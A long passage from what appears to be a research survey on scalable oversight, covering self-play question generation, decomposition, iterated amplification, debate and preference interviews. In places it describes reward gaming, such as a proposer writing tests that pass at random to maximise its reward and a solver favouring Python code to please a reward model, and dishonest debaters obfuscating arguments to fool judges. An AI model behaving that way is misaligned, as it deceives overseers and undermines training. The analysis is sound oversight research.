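The method still raised scores. A model with three billion parameters improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on word problems with linear equations. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly. That version reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on the word problems, so about 11 of the 16 points gained on word problems may come from better formatting. In another version, only the solver learned, and it still reached 93.4% on multiplication. Practice clearly helped, but these results give little evidence that the proposer had learned to write better questions. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best test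 result from 100 training steps.

### Scoring answers that nobody can count

A vote works only if answers can match exactly, which rules out most of what people ask of a chatbot. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a reward model instead. In each round the proposer writes $N$ requests, the solver answers each one $G$ times, and the reward model gives every answer a score $R$. The average score for request $q_i$ is

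$$V(q_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q_i, a_i^j)$$

Training then compares each answer with the average for its request, and each request with the average $\bar V$ for all the requests:

$$A_{\text{solver}}(q_i, a_i^j) = R(q_i, a_i^j) - V(q_i) \qquad A_{\text{proposer}}(q_i) = \bar V - V(q_i)$$

Training makes an output more likely if its value of $A$ is positive. Suppose that three requests have average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.5, so the proposer's values are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, and training pushes the proposer towards requests like the third. The answers to the third request may have scored badly because the request was hard or because it made no sense.

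To guard against nonsense, Kuba and colleagues used a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a quality score from 0 to 7. The original model assigns this score to each request and answer, and the score counts towards both roles' rewards. Before they added it, some runs broke down. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not the user could have wanted any. The criteria for the score include whether the request is clear and whether the user would probably like the answer, but none covers whether the answer is true or the request was worth making.

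To test the method, GPT-4o compared the self-trained model's answers with those of the original Llama model. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the time, since ties are common. The self-trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons, against 40.9% for a model trained on requests from an existing dataset. After self-play, that second model's win rate rose to 43.1%, but it got worse at typical chatbot requests.

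The proposer's requests became strange as training went on. One request, generated after 1,000 iterations, was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's answer included a warning that this might be impossible, but still gave a design. It also put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A judge that scores how helpful an answer seems can easily miss such an error.

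### Checking answers by running code

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Absolute Zero, a method from May 2025 in which one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. Before the model tries to solve a task, a computer checks it and produces the correct solution. For instance, the model might propose a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, along with the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Python runs the program and gets 20. The model then has to predict the output from the program and the list. In other tasks, it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

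The proposer earns $1 - p$, where $p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that are right, but it earns nothing when $p = 0$. Because Python computes the answer, a mistake shared by most attempts can no longer become the answer key. For the problem that most attempts answered with 235, Python would return about 235.69, the three right attempts would earn the reward, and the proposer would earn 0.7.

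But an exact checker did not produce the best overall scores. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Absolute Zero raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.9 to 52.8, while R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, raised it to 53.7. The comparison is loose because they took the Absolute Zero figures from another paper. Code is also a narrow source of questions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master the language but would never learn what is in the software people have built with it.

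It also matters who writes the tests. In their coding experiments, Chen and colleagues had the proposer write five tests along with each problem. The solver earned the fraction of tests that its program passed, and the proposer earned 1 if the program passed some tests but not all. This raised accuracy on programming problems from 32.0% to 39.1%. The reward formula has a flaw that they do not discuss. If the problem is easy and the solver's program is correct, but the proposer made a mistake in one test, the program passes only four of the five. The solver then loses a fifth of its reward even though its program is right, and the proposer earns 1. The proposer would have earned 0 if all five tests had been correct.

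Wei and colleagues avoid much of this by starting from real software. The proposer takes a working program, breaks it, and then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver receives the broken program and the missing tests and has to make all the tests pass again. A repair must exist, because the original program passed. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.

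Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model scored higher than it did when trained on the same programs with bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

### Writing easier relatives of an unsolved problem

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 mathematics problems to guide the proposer. The problems are written in Lean and range from school to undergraduate level. For each problem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem. One unsolved problem concerned the sides of a triangle, and the proposer wrote a version that assumed the sides were in order of length. A mathematician might make the same assumption, because the original proof has to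 treat the possible orderings one by one.

The solver makes eight attempts at each theorem, old or new, and Lean checks them. The proposer does not have to supply an answer or a test, since a formal statement already fixes what would count as a proof. A third role, the Guide, judges the new theorem, and the proposer's reward is a product:

$$R_P = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1 - s$, but it is 0 if none succeed or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it contains redundant assumptions (1 if it does, 0 if not). Then

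$$R_{\text{guide}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

with a score of 0 for any theorem whose complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose that two attempts in eight succeed, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. A fairly relevant theorem with a simple conclusion might score 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its $R_{\text{guide}}$ is 6, and the proposer earns 4.5 before rescaling. An equally difficult theorem with a tangled conclusion earns nothing.

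The method solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the set, about 7% more than reinforcement learning alone. It solved nearly a tenth of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary method never solved, though it also ran for longer. Their seven-billion-parameter model also solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which trained on those problems and got credit for any it solved at any point in millions of attempts.

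Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one version, they never showed the proposer the unsolved problems and rewarded it only for difficulty. It wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more of the original problems than it did without a proposer. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that practice problems can be suitably difficult and still not help the solver with the problems it is meant to solve.

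### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

Unlike Lean, a majority vote can accept a wrong answer because it is popular, and votes become less reliable as a proposer gets better at writing hard questions. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and the solver makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so voting makes a solver that is usually wrong even less accurate. When wrong answers are more varied, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but the risk that a wrong answer wins still grows as questions get harder.

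R-Zero, from August 2025, rewards its proposer for questions near the middle of the range. In the form that Yu and colleagues give, the proposer earns

$$1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself. Since there is no answer key, $p$ can only be the share of attempts that agree with the majority. In the two arithmetic examples, the question with seven correct answers would earn 0.6 and the question with six wrong answers would earn 0.8.

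The accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% during training, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). By the end, more than a third of the answers the solver learned from were wrong. In a similar system for questions about images, label accuracy fell from an estimated 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Some of the questions have no right answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's five rounds, used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge them, and found a growing share of invalid ones. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the answers agree, and this filter raised the share further. This may be because invalid questions produce disagreement, just as moderately hard ones do. If a problem asks how many apples Tom has left after he eats some of his twelve, different attempts will guess different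 numbers, which makes the question look hard.

The researchers then built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. One set included 507 invalid questions. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507 while keeping their subject and difficulty about the same. The researchers concluded from the comparison that invalid questions are one cause of the solver's decline.

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's pseudo-labels became more accurate even as the questions got harder. The method starts from easy questions with correct labels and moves on to harder ones as the model improves. With labels for only 10% of the data, all of it easy, it did better than training on the fully labelled set. But the harder questions came from an existing dataset, so the model only chose among problems that somebody had already stated.

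### Hard questions that teach nothing

Even with a perfect checker, a proposer can earn its reward without giving the solver anything useful to learn. Wei and colleagues set out how this could happen in theory. If a share $s$ of repairs succeed, their proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the automatic checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

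If the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward for a valid bug is

$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. At lower values, the risk that all eight attempts fail outweighs the gain from greater difficulty. So a clever proposer could write a test that ignores the repair, draws a random number, and passes 26% of the time. It would earn the best possible reward forever, while the solver could do nothing to improve. Requiring tests to behave the same way every time would not fully solve this, because the proposer could derive the "random" number from the text of the solver's code.

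A more ordinary proposer could pick one kind of problem and keep making it harder in the same way. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits. However good the solver becomes, there will be some length at which it fails about three times in four. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision challenger. Although they advocate self-play, they conclude that developers should not run it for too long, because more of it brings the proposer closer to its best strategy, which may teach the solver nothing. In chess, by contrast, more self-play brings a program closer to perfect play.

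Milder versions of this can occur without a scheming proposer. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better bugs by telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times their normal length. The proposer had plainly stopped writing sensible mathematics, but the estimated limit fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop not far above the 1.1 points they treat as noise.

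R-Zero's questions also grew very long. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of wording in the questions fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps, then seemed to recover as the questions became longer. They think the recovery is an illusion, because a long question naturally contains more distinct phrases. The questions did get harder, but Yu and colleagues also attribute this to length. *D$^2$Evo* (2026) reports instead that the difficulty of R-Zero's questions soon stopped rising. The two groups measured difficulty differently, and neither found that the proposer kept inventing deeper problems.

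### What a little human data changes

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with a small number of human questions. They took between 1% and 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions from the web. Before writing each question, the proposer is given between zero and five of these as examples, and the solver trains on both the human questions and the new ones. The proposer's reward formula is the same as R-Zero's.

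With 5% of the data, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, three points above R-Zero and slightly above a model trained on the whole dataset. A smaller model also beat R-Zero but scored 50.7, well below the 54.3 reached with the whole dataset. The length and variety of the new questions stayed stable. Written material can also provide an anchor. In the same comparison, a method whose proposer draws questions from documents, so that the text supplies the answers, beat R-Zero at both model sizes.

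Human questions from one subject also generally helped the model most in that subject. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to control how a model develops. A supervisor could therefore choose a few questions to steer the thousands that the model writes, but only towards subjects she already knows to include.

### What the supervisor still supplies

No method here runs without human choices, although several of the papers describe their training as "data-free" or "zero data".

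| Method | What decides whether an answer is correct | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | Majority vote | A topic and a format |
| Chen and colleagues, programming | Tests that the proposer writes | A topic, a format and the means to run code |
| Kuba and colleagues | A reward model | The kind of task, the reward model and the quality criteria |
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | Python and three families of task |
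| R-Zero | Majority vote | A prompt, a target difficulty and a penalty for repetition |
| Yu and colleagues | Majority vote, plus human answers | R-Zero's ingredients and roughly 2,300 to 11,600 human questions |
| Wei and colleagues | The software's tests | Working programs, instructions for making bugs and automatic checks |
| Bailey and colleagues | Lean | The unsolved problems, Lean and the Guide's rubric |

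Some of this work is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues had to revise their prompts repeatedly to get usable problems. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rubric after a long trial run in which they read the new theorems, noted their flaws, and told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. The Guide applies their taste to more theorems than they could judge by hand. They could form that taste because they could read the theorems and tell which ones were bad.

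### Difficulty and worth

All these groups wanted to make models more capable, and they measured success on kinds of task that people had chosen, such as multiplication problems, chatbot requests and software bugs. Their results show that a model can get better at answering people's questions by practising on questions it wrote itself. But a supervisor who does not know what to ask needs some of the model's questions to be ones she should have asked.

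The reward formulas give a proposer no incentive to write such questions. In Chen and colleagues' method for mathematics and in Absolute Zero, the reward for a question depends only on the share of attempts that agree or succeed. Suppose the solver is right four times in ten both when it multiplies two long numbers and when it says whether a water treatment leaves a by-product that damages the kidneys. The two questions earn the same reward. If the by-product is easy to predict once somebody mentions it, the solver will always be right, and the more important question will earn nothing. Many questions that people fail to ask are easy in this way, like Hart's question about his driveway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that questions are relevant or interesting.

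The Guide comes closest to rewarding questions for their worth, because it rates theorems by whether they would help with a particular unsolved problem. That could help a supervisor who can state a large problem but not the smaller questions that lead to it. The smaller questions matter, though, only because someone chose the large problem. Bailey and colleagues also expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, since which questions are useful stepping stones will change as the solver improves.

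Adding a question's worth to the reward would require a way to judge that worth. In the Stanford study, expert reviewers of untested research ideas agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, and they overrated the AI's ideas. A proposer trained on such scores could learn to write questions that impress reviewers, much as one solver learned that a reward model gave Python code high scores. Agents that propose research ideas and models that write audits of other models have the same problem whenever training rewards them for a reader's approval.

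A supervisor would also find it hard to notice when the questions had gone wrong. Researchers discovered R-Zero's invalid questions by using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the one in training, and Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply correct answers when they measured difficulty. A supervisor of the most capable model available has no stronger model to use. She can read the questions herself, but Wei and colleagues doubt that a model's language would stay understandable through long self-play without continued exposure to human writing. They recommend stopping well before that point and keeping the proposer close to real material.

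Reading the questions may still be the most promising use of these methods for oversight. Unlike the solver, a supervisor does not need difficult questions, or thousands of them. The engineer with the water treatment needs one question about by-products while she can still order the laboratory test. To help her, a proposer would have to write questions whose answers would change what she does, and its training would have to measure whether they did.

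## Letting the model break the problem into parts

A supervisor who already has a large question may only need the smaller questions that lead to its answer. Suppose a city official must choose between two plans for a transit system. Each plan runs to hundreds of pages, and nobody will know for ten years how well either works. According to one plan, a new tunnel will carry 18,000 passengers an hour. The official cannot judge the whole plan, but she can ask how many trains the signals allow through each hour and how many people a train holds. If the answers are 24 and 600, the tunnel can carry only 14,400 passengers an hour.

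Splitting a question like this is called decomposition, and the original question is called the root question. Several of the main proposals for scalable oversight rely on decomposition.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned decomposition into a training method. A person, H, works with several copies of the model, X:

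1. H reads a question and writes a subquestion that would help her answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches X to give the combined answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. H starts again with the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns only the simple answers she can give without help. Once X can give those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Because the method has no separate measure of a good answer, X has to learn what counts as good from how H splits questions and weighs the results, including her value judgments on matters such as cost and convenience.

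Doing this by hand would take too long. If H splits a root question into five subquestions and repeats this until there are four levels of subquestions, she gets $5^4 = 625$ leaf questions, which are simple enough to answer directly. She has to split and recombine $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ questions. At ten minutes each, that takes 26 hours for one answer, and a fifth level would raise it to about 130 hours.

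With training, H and X don't have to work through all 780 subquestions in the tree for every root question. Once X has learned to answer leaf questions, H can answer a question one level up by consulting five copies of X, and X learns to give that answer by itself. After four such rounds, X can attempt the root question in one step, and each training example has required only five subquestions. To save more of H's time, a second model, H′, learns from recordings of how she splits questions and combines answers, then takes her place in producing the training data.

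Small errors can still add up. If a root answer depends on all 625 leaf answers and each is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, there is only a 54% chance that all of them are right. The trained model may also reach its answers in a completely different way from H. A supervisor who wants to see the steps behind an answer has to split the question again.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, X learned to find where one of 64 items ends up after the same rearrangement is repeated up to 63 times. To find where an item lands after 12 rearrangements, H asks where it lands after 6, and then where an item starting from that position lands after 6 more. With amplification, X learned all five problems almost as fast as with training on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000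 and 24,000 examples of splitting questions and combining answers for each problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

But H in these experiments was a short program the researchers wrote. They acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real problems. Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary when OpenAI announced it.

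### Splitting by a fixed rule

A few years later, OpenAI researchers tried decomposition with human judges. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. They used a simple rule to cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, but they checked each summary only against the passage or summaries it was based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

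Paid reviewers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than human ones. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step.

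Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the summary against only that passage could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to mention in a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even though every chapter summary is reasonable.

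The researchers could use a fixed rule because every part of the job was the same kind of task, which is true of few research questions. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a developer began with a trivial way of splitting questions about scientific papers, compared the results with known correct answers, and refined the steps that had failed. This makes the splitting more flexible, but the developer needs correct answers to find the failures. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, concludes that decompositions written entirely by people suit tasks with well-understood procedures but are hard to adapt to particular cases.

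### Splitting by the model

A model can write a new decomposition for each case. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a model that learned to split solutions to programming problems into parts that people could repair. The researchers rewarded it according to whether people succeeded in the repair and how quickly. A supervisor could use the same measure for other work, as long as somebody can tell when a repair has succeeded.

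More recent work on oversight has mostly used models to split the job of judging an answer. A judge works through a checklist, often called a rubric, instead of asking whether a report is good overall, and training can use the score as a reward. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a simple way to produce one. A model reads only the user's request, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how an answer might fail, and writes four to seven questions that someone can check separately.

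Checklists written by models can be much worse than ones written by people. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) used both kinds to judge correct and flawed reports, passing a report only if it met every item. Depending on which model was the judge, the human-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports, while the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%. Changing the format made little difference, and after the model had reviewed and reworded its own questions three times, its checklist still passed only 5.6%.

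Long checklists are especially prone to this. If a correct report has an 80% chance of meeting each of twelve independent items, it has only a 7% chance of meeting them all. In the experiment, the model's four highest-ranked items together passed 20.8% of correct reports, and its top twelve passed 4.2%. The twelve items caught every flawed report, which is expected of a checklist that rejects almost everything.

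Nearly all the items that failed correct reports asked for something outside the assignment, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) offers a remedy, which is to make the model support every item with an exact quotation from the task. This should remove many irrelevant demands, but it would also remove useful questions that the supervisor had not thought to ask. If the engineer's instructions mention only bacteria and clarity, the model has nothing to quote in support of a question about by-products. Neither paper discusses this trade-off. A supervisor who wants the model to notice what she has missed must allow some questions that go beyond her instructions, and then work out which ones matter.

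Model-written checklists can also leave out what an expert would look for. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they tend to stress general qualities such as clarity and coherence and include too little that requires specialist knowledge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing checklists on guidance from human experts or a good substitute. This advice is sensible for medicine, where experts know what a good answer contains, but harder to follow for a problem that nobody has worked on.

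Models do better at splitting questions that need a chain of facts. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), researchers read 120 model-written decompositions of such questions and found that strong open models produced usable ones in most cases. For these questions, the researchers had a reference version to compare with each decomposition.

Without correct goals to learn from, training may make a model worse at splitting up problems while the overall score improves. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) reports on a system in which one model sets intermediate goals and another writes code to reach them. When the researchers also trained the first model on correct goals, 75% to 80% of its goals were right. When they trained it only on whether the code worked, 2% to 9% were. Someone watching only the training reward would have missed this, because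 the second model still learned to solve over half of the training tasks. But the system solved fewer than 20% of new ones.

None of these experiments had a model split an open research question for a person who then had to judge the answer. They show that models can produce useful subquestions when someone has a good standard for judging them, but give little reason to expect this without such a standard.

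### Recursive reward modeling and debate

Two relatives of amplification also start from a root question. In recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person uses AI helpers to rate work that she could not rate alone. A reward model learns from her ratings and helps train a more capable model, which can then help her rate harder work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this as a chain of increasingly capable reward models. Wu and colleagues note that their method fits the description because summaries of individual passages helped people judge the summaries built from them.

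In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, two models argue over an answer and a person judges which one wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the disagreement to a single step, where the function uses shared code. The first model cites the documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company uses. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

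A debate therefore follows one path through the tree. If each claim splits into five subclaims, over four levels, the critic chooses a subclaim four times and the judge checks one leaf claim instead of 625. This works if the critic can find a false subclaim at each level.

Most experiments on debate have used questions with known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several that compared debate with a single model arguing for an answer. When that model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. In the human tests, many of the judges' mistakes came from the model hiding the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers code and logic problems and limits its conclusions to settings where a judge can check intermediate steps.

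### When nobody can find the false step

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

Her example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a very large number is prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find those primes in a reasonable time. Suppose a debater falsely claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. The opponent can use the quick test to find out that a factor exists, but to win the debate it has to say which range contains one. If it guesses, the debater splits that range into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

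Suppose exactly one leaf claim in the tree with 625 leaves is false and nobody can tell which. An opponent that chooses at random will find it in one debate out of 625. The liar wins the other 624, so training on the judge's verdicts rewards the models for this kind of lie.

The random challenges of an interactive proof would expose such a liar, but debate covers many questions for which nobody has that kind of procedure. Amplification has a similar weakness, because H may receive 625 plausible answers from X and be unable to tell which one is wrong.

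### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the false step. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats. In the final round a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover earns

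$$r = a\,(z - p)$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's probability, and $z$ is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets $a$ to 1 to indicate that $p$ is too low, to −1 to indicate that $p$ is too high, and to 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether the estimate for a claim fits the estimates for its parts.

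Suppose the prover presents five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.8. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time. On average it earns

$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

It would also average zero by saying the estimate is too high. An honest prover that knows all five subclaims are true would earn 0.2 every time. The prover also gets a starting reward, which is larger when the estimator assigns a higher probability to the prover's original answer. In the prime number example, the estimator can run the quick test and assign that answer a probability near zero.

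Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own against a dishonest prover while using a limited amount of extra computation. An honest prover can win too, but only under stronger assumptions. It must be able to answer every subquestion that might come up, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable at a given step if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

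$$\Pr(\text{combined answer is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. The claim fails only if at least 50 of the 200, or a quarter, are wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is far less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so $\rho$ is 100.

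The protocol rejects a correct argument that is too unstable, because it cannot tell it from an obfuscated lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The estimator's extra computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few parts at a time. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a single debate can still end in a wrong verdict. The paper's original main theorem had an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability. The paper leaves tests with language models to future work.

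They also assume the person gives the right answer in the final round. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, think this will often be unrealistic in alignment research. One subquestion might be how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, and experts could disagree about that for years. Splitting the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

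Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing methods do not properly combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator can state that two subclaims are likely to fail together. But it can do so only for the few subclaims it is evaluating, while a shared mistake might affect a whole body of research.

### Where the root question comes from

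All these methods start with a question supplied from outside. In prover-estimator debate, it comes from a collection fixed before training begins. Christiano and colleagues also draw questions from a collection, which has to include the questions people care about and all the subquestions that might come up. They write that in a realistic setting, the system's designer would be responsible for assembling this collection.

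Even a perfect decomposition can therefore leave out what the supervisor most needs to know. Suppose the engineer asks which water treatment is the cheapest way to remove bacteria and leave the water clear. Good subquestions would cover how many bacteria survive, how cloudy the water is and what the chemicals cost. Whether a by-product damages people's kidneys is irrelevant to her question, so a good decomposition need not include it. She could check every answer, find them all correct, and still choose a harmful treatment.

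A debate might not help her, because neither model gains by mentioning the by-product if it has nothing to do with who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make the related point that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, a debater can often choose among several true arguments that would win, and so influence what else the judge learns. In their mathematical model, a small bias in each round can convey information that builds up over the debate without changing the verdict.

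The engineer would do better to ask whether the water is safe to drink. A model could then split the question into bacteria, metals and by-products, and she would learn of a danger she had never considered. In a similar example from Christiano and colleagues, about a transit system, one subtask is to search each design for risks or possible problems. Decomposition can thus turn a broad worry into a specific question, which is probably the most useful thing it does for a supervisor who does not know exactly what to ask. She still needs to have the broad worry, though, and she cannot tell from the list of parts whether it is complete.

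The subquestions may also use concepts she lacks. Suppose the Aristotelian physicist asks where Mars stood in the sky on a night five thousand years ago. He understands the question, but nobody recorded the answer. A model might split the question into others about how strongly the Sun and Jupiter pull on Mars. He has no concept of such a pull, so he finds these questions harder to judge than the original. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem if AI systems base safety arguments on concepts unfamiliar to people.

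This cannot happen in the original form of amplification, because H writes the subquestions herself. But then the copies of X can help her only with questions she knows how to split. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently sophisticated X might eventually take over the splitting, which would remove that limit but also the guarantee that she understands the parts. If the physicist insisted that the model use only circles, as his own astronomers do, he could follow every step but would probably get a worse answer.

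## Letting the model advise the supervisor on what to ask

A supervisor can split up a question only if she already has one. If she has only a vague wish or worry, a model might help earlier. It could interview her about what she wants, tell her what she has overlooked, write tests she would not have written, or teach her a concept she lacks. Researchers have worked on all four, though seldom for this purpose.

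### Interviewing the supervisor

People often cannot fully describe what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked some yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for some to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

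Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would answer yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the answer was yes and 0.2 if it was no. Interviews produced better final scores than written paragraphs in 6 out of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

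For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. This may be noise, but some participants had misdescribed their own preferences. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In one interview, GPT-4 asked whether addresses should have a maximum length, and the participant asked for a limit of 128 characters on each part. Participants also reported that the interviews raised points they had not anticipated. A five-minute interview might be enough for someone like Hart, who only needed to hear that a restriction was possible.

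But an interview mainly carries information from the person to the model, and a supervisor who is missing something needs information to flow the other way. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) brings Bayesian statistics to such interviews. In the usual Bayesian approach, the interviewer asks the question whose answer should be most informative. If it expects a yes with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

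$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. Suppose a model interviews the engineer who wants a new water treatment. It has no idea whether she prefers tablets or a liquid, so that question is worth a full bit. It is 99% sure that she would object to a by-product that damages the kidneys, so asking about that is worth only 0.08 bits. The model asks about tablets, and she never hears about the by-product. An interviewer designed only to learn her preferences has little reason to bring up a danger when her reaction to it is obvious.

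### Asking what she has missed

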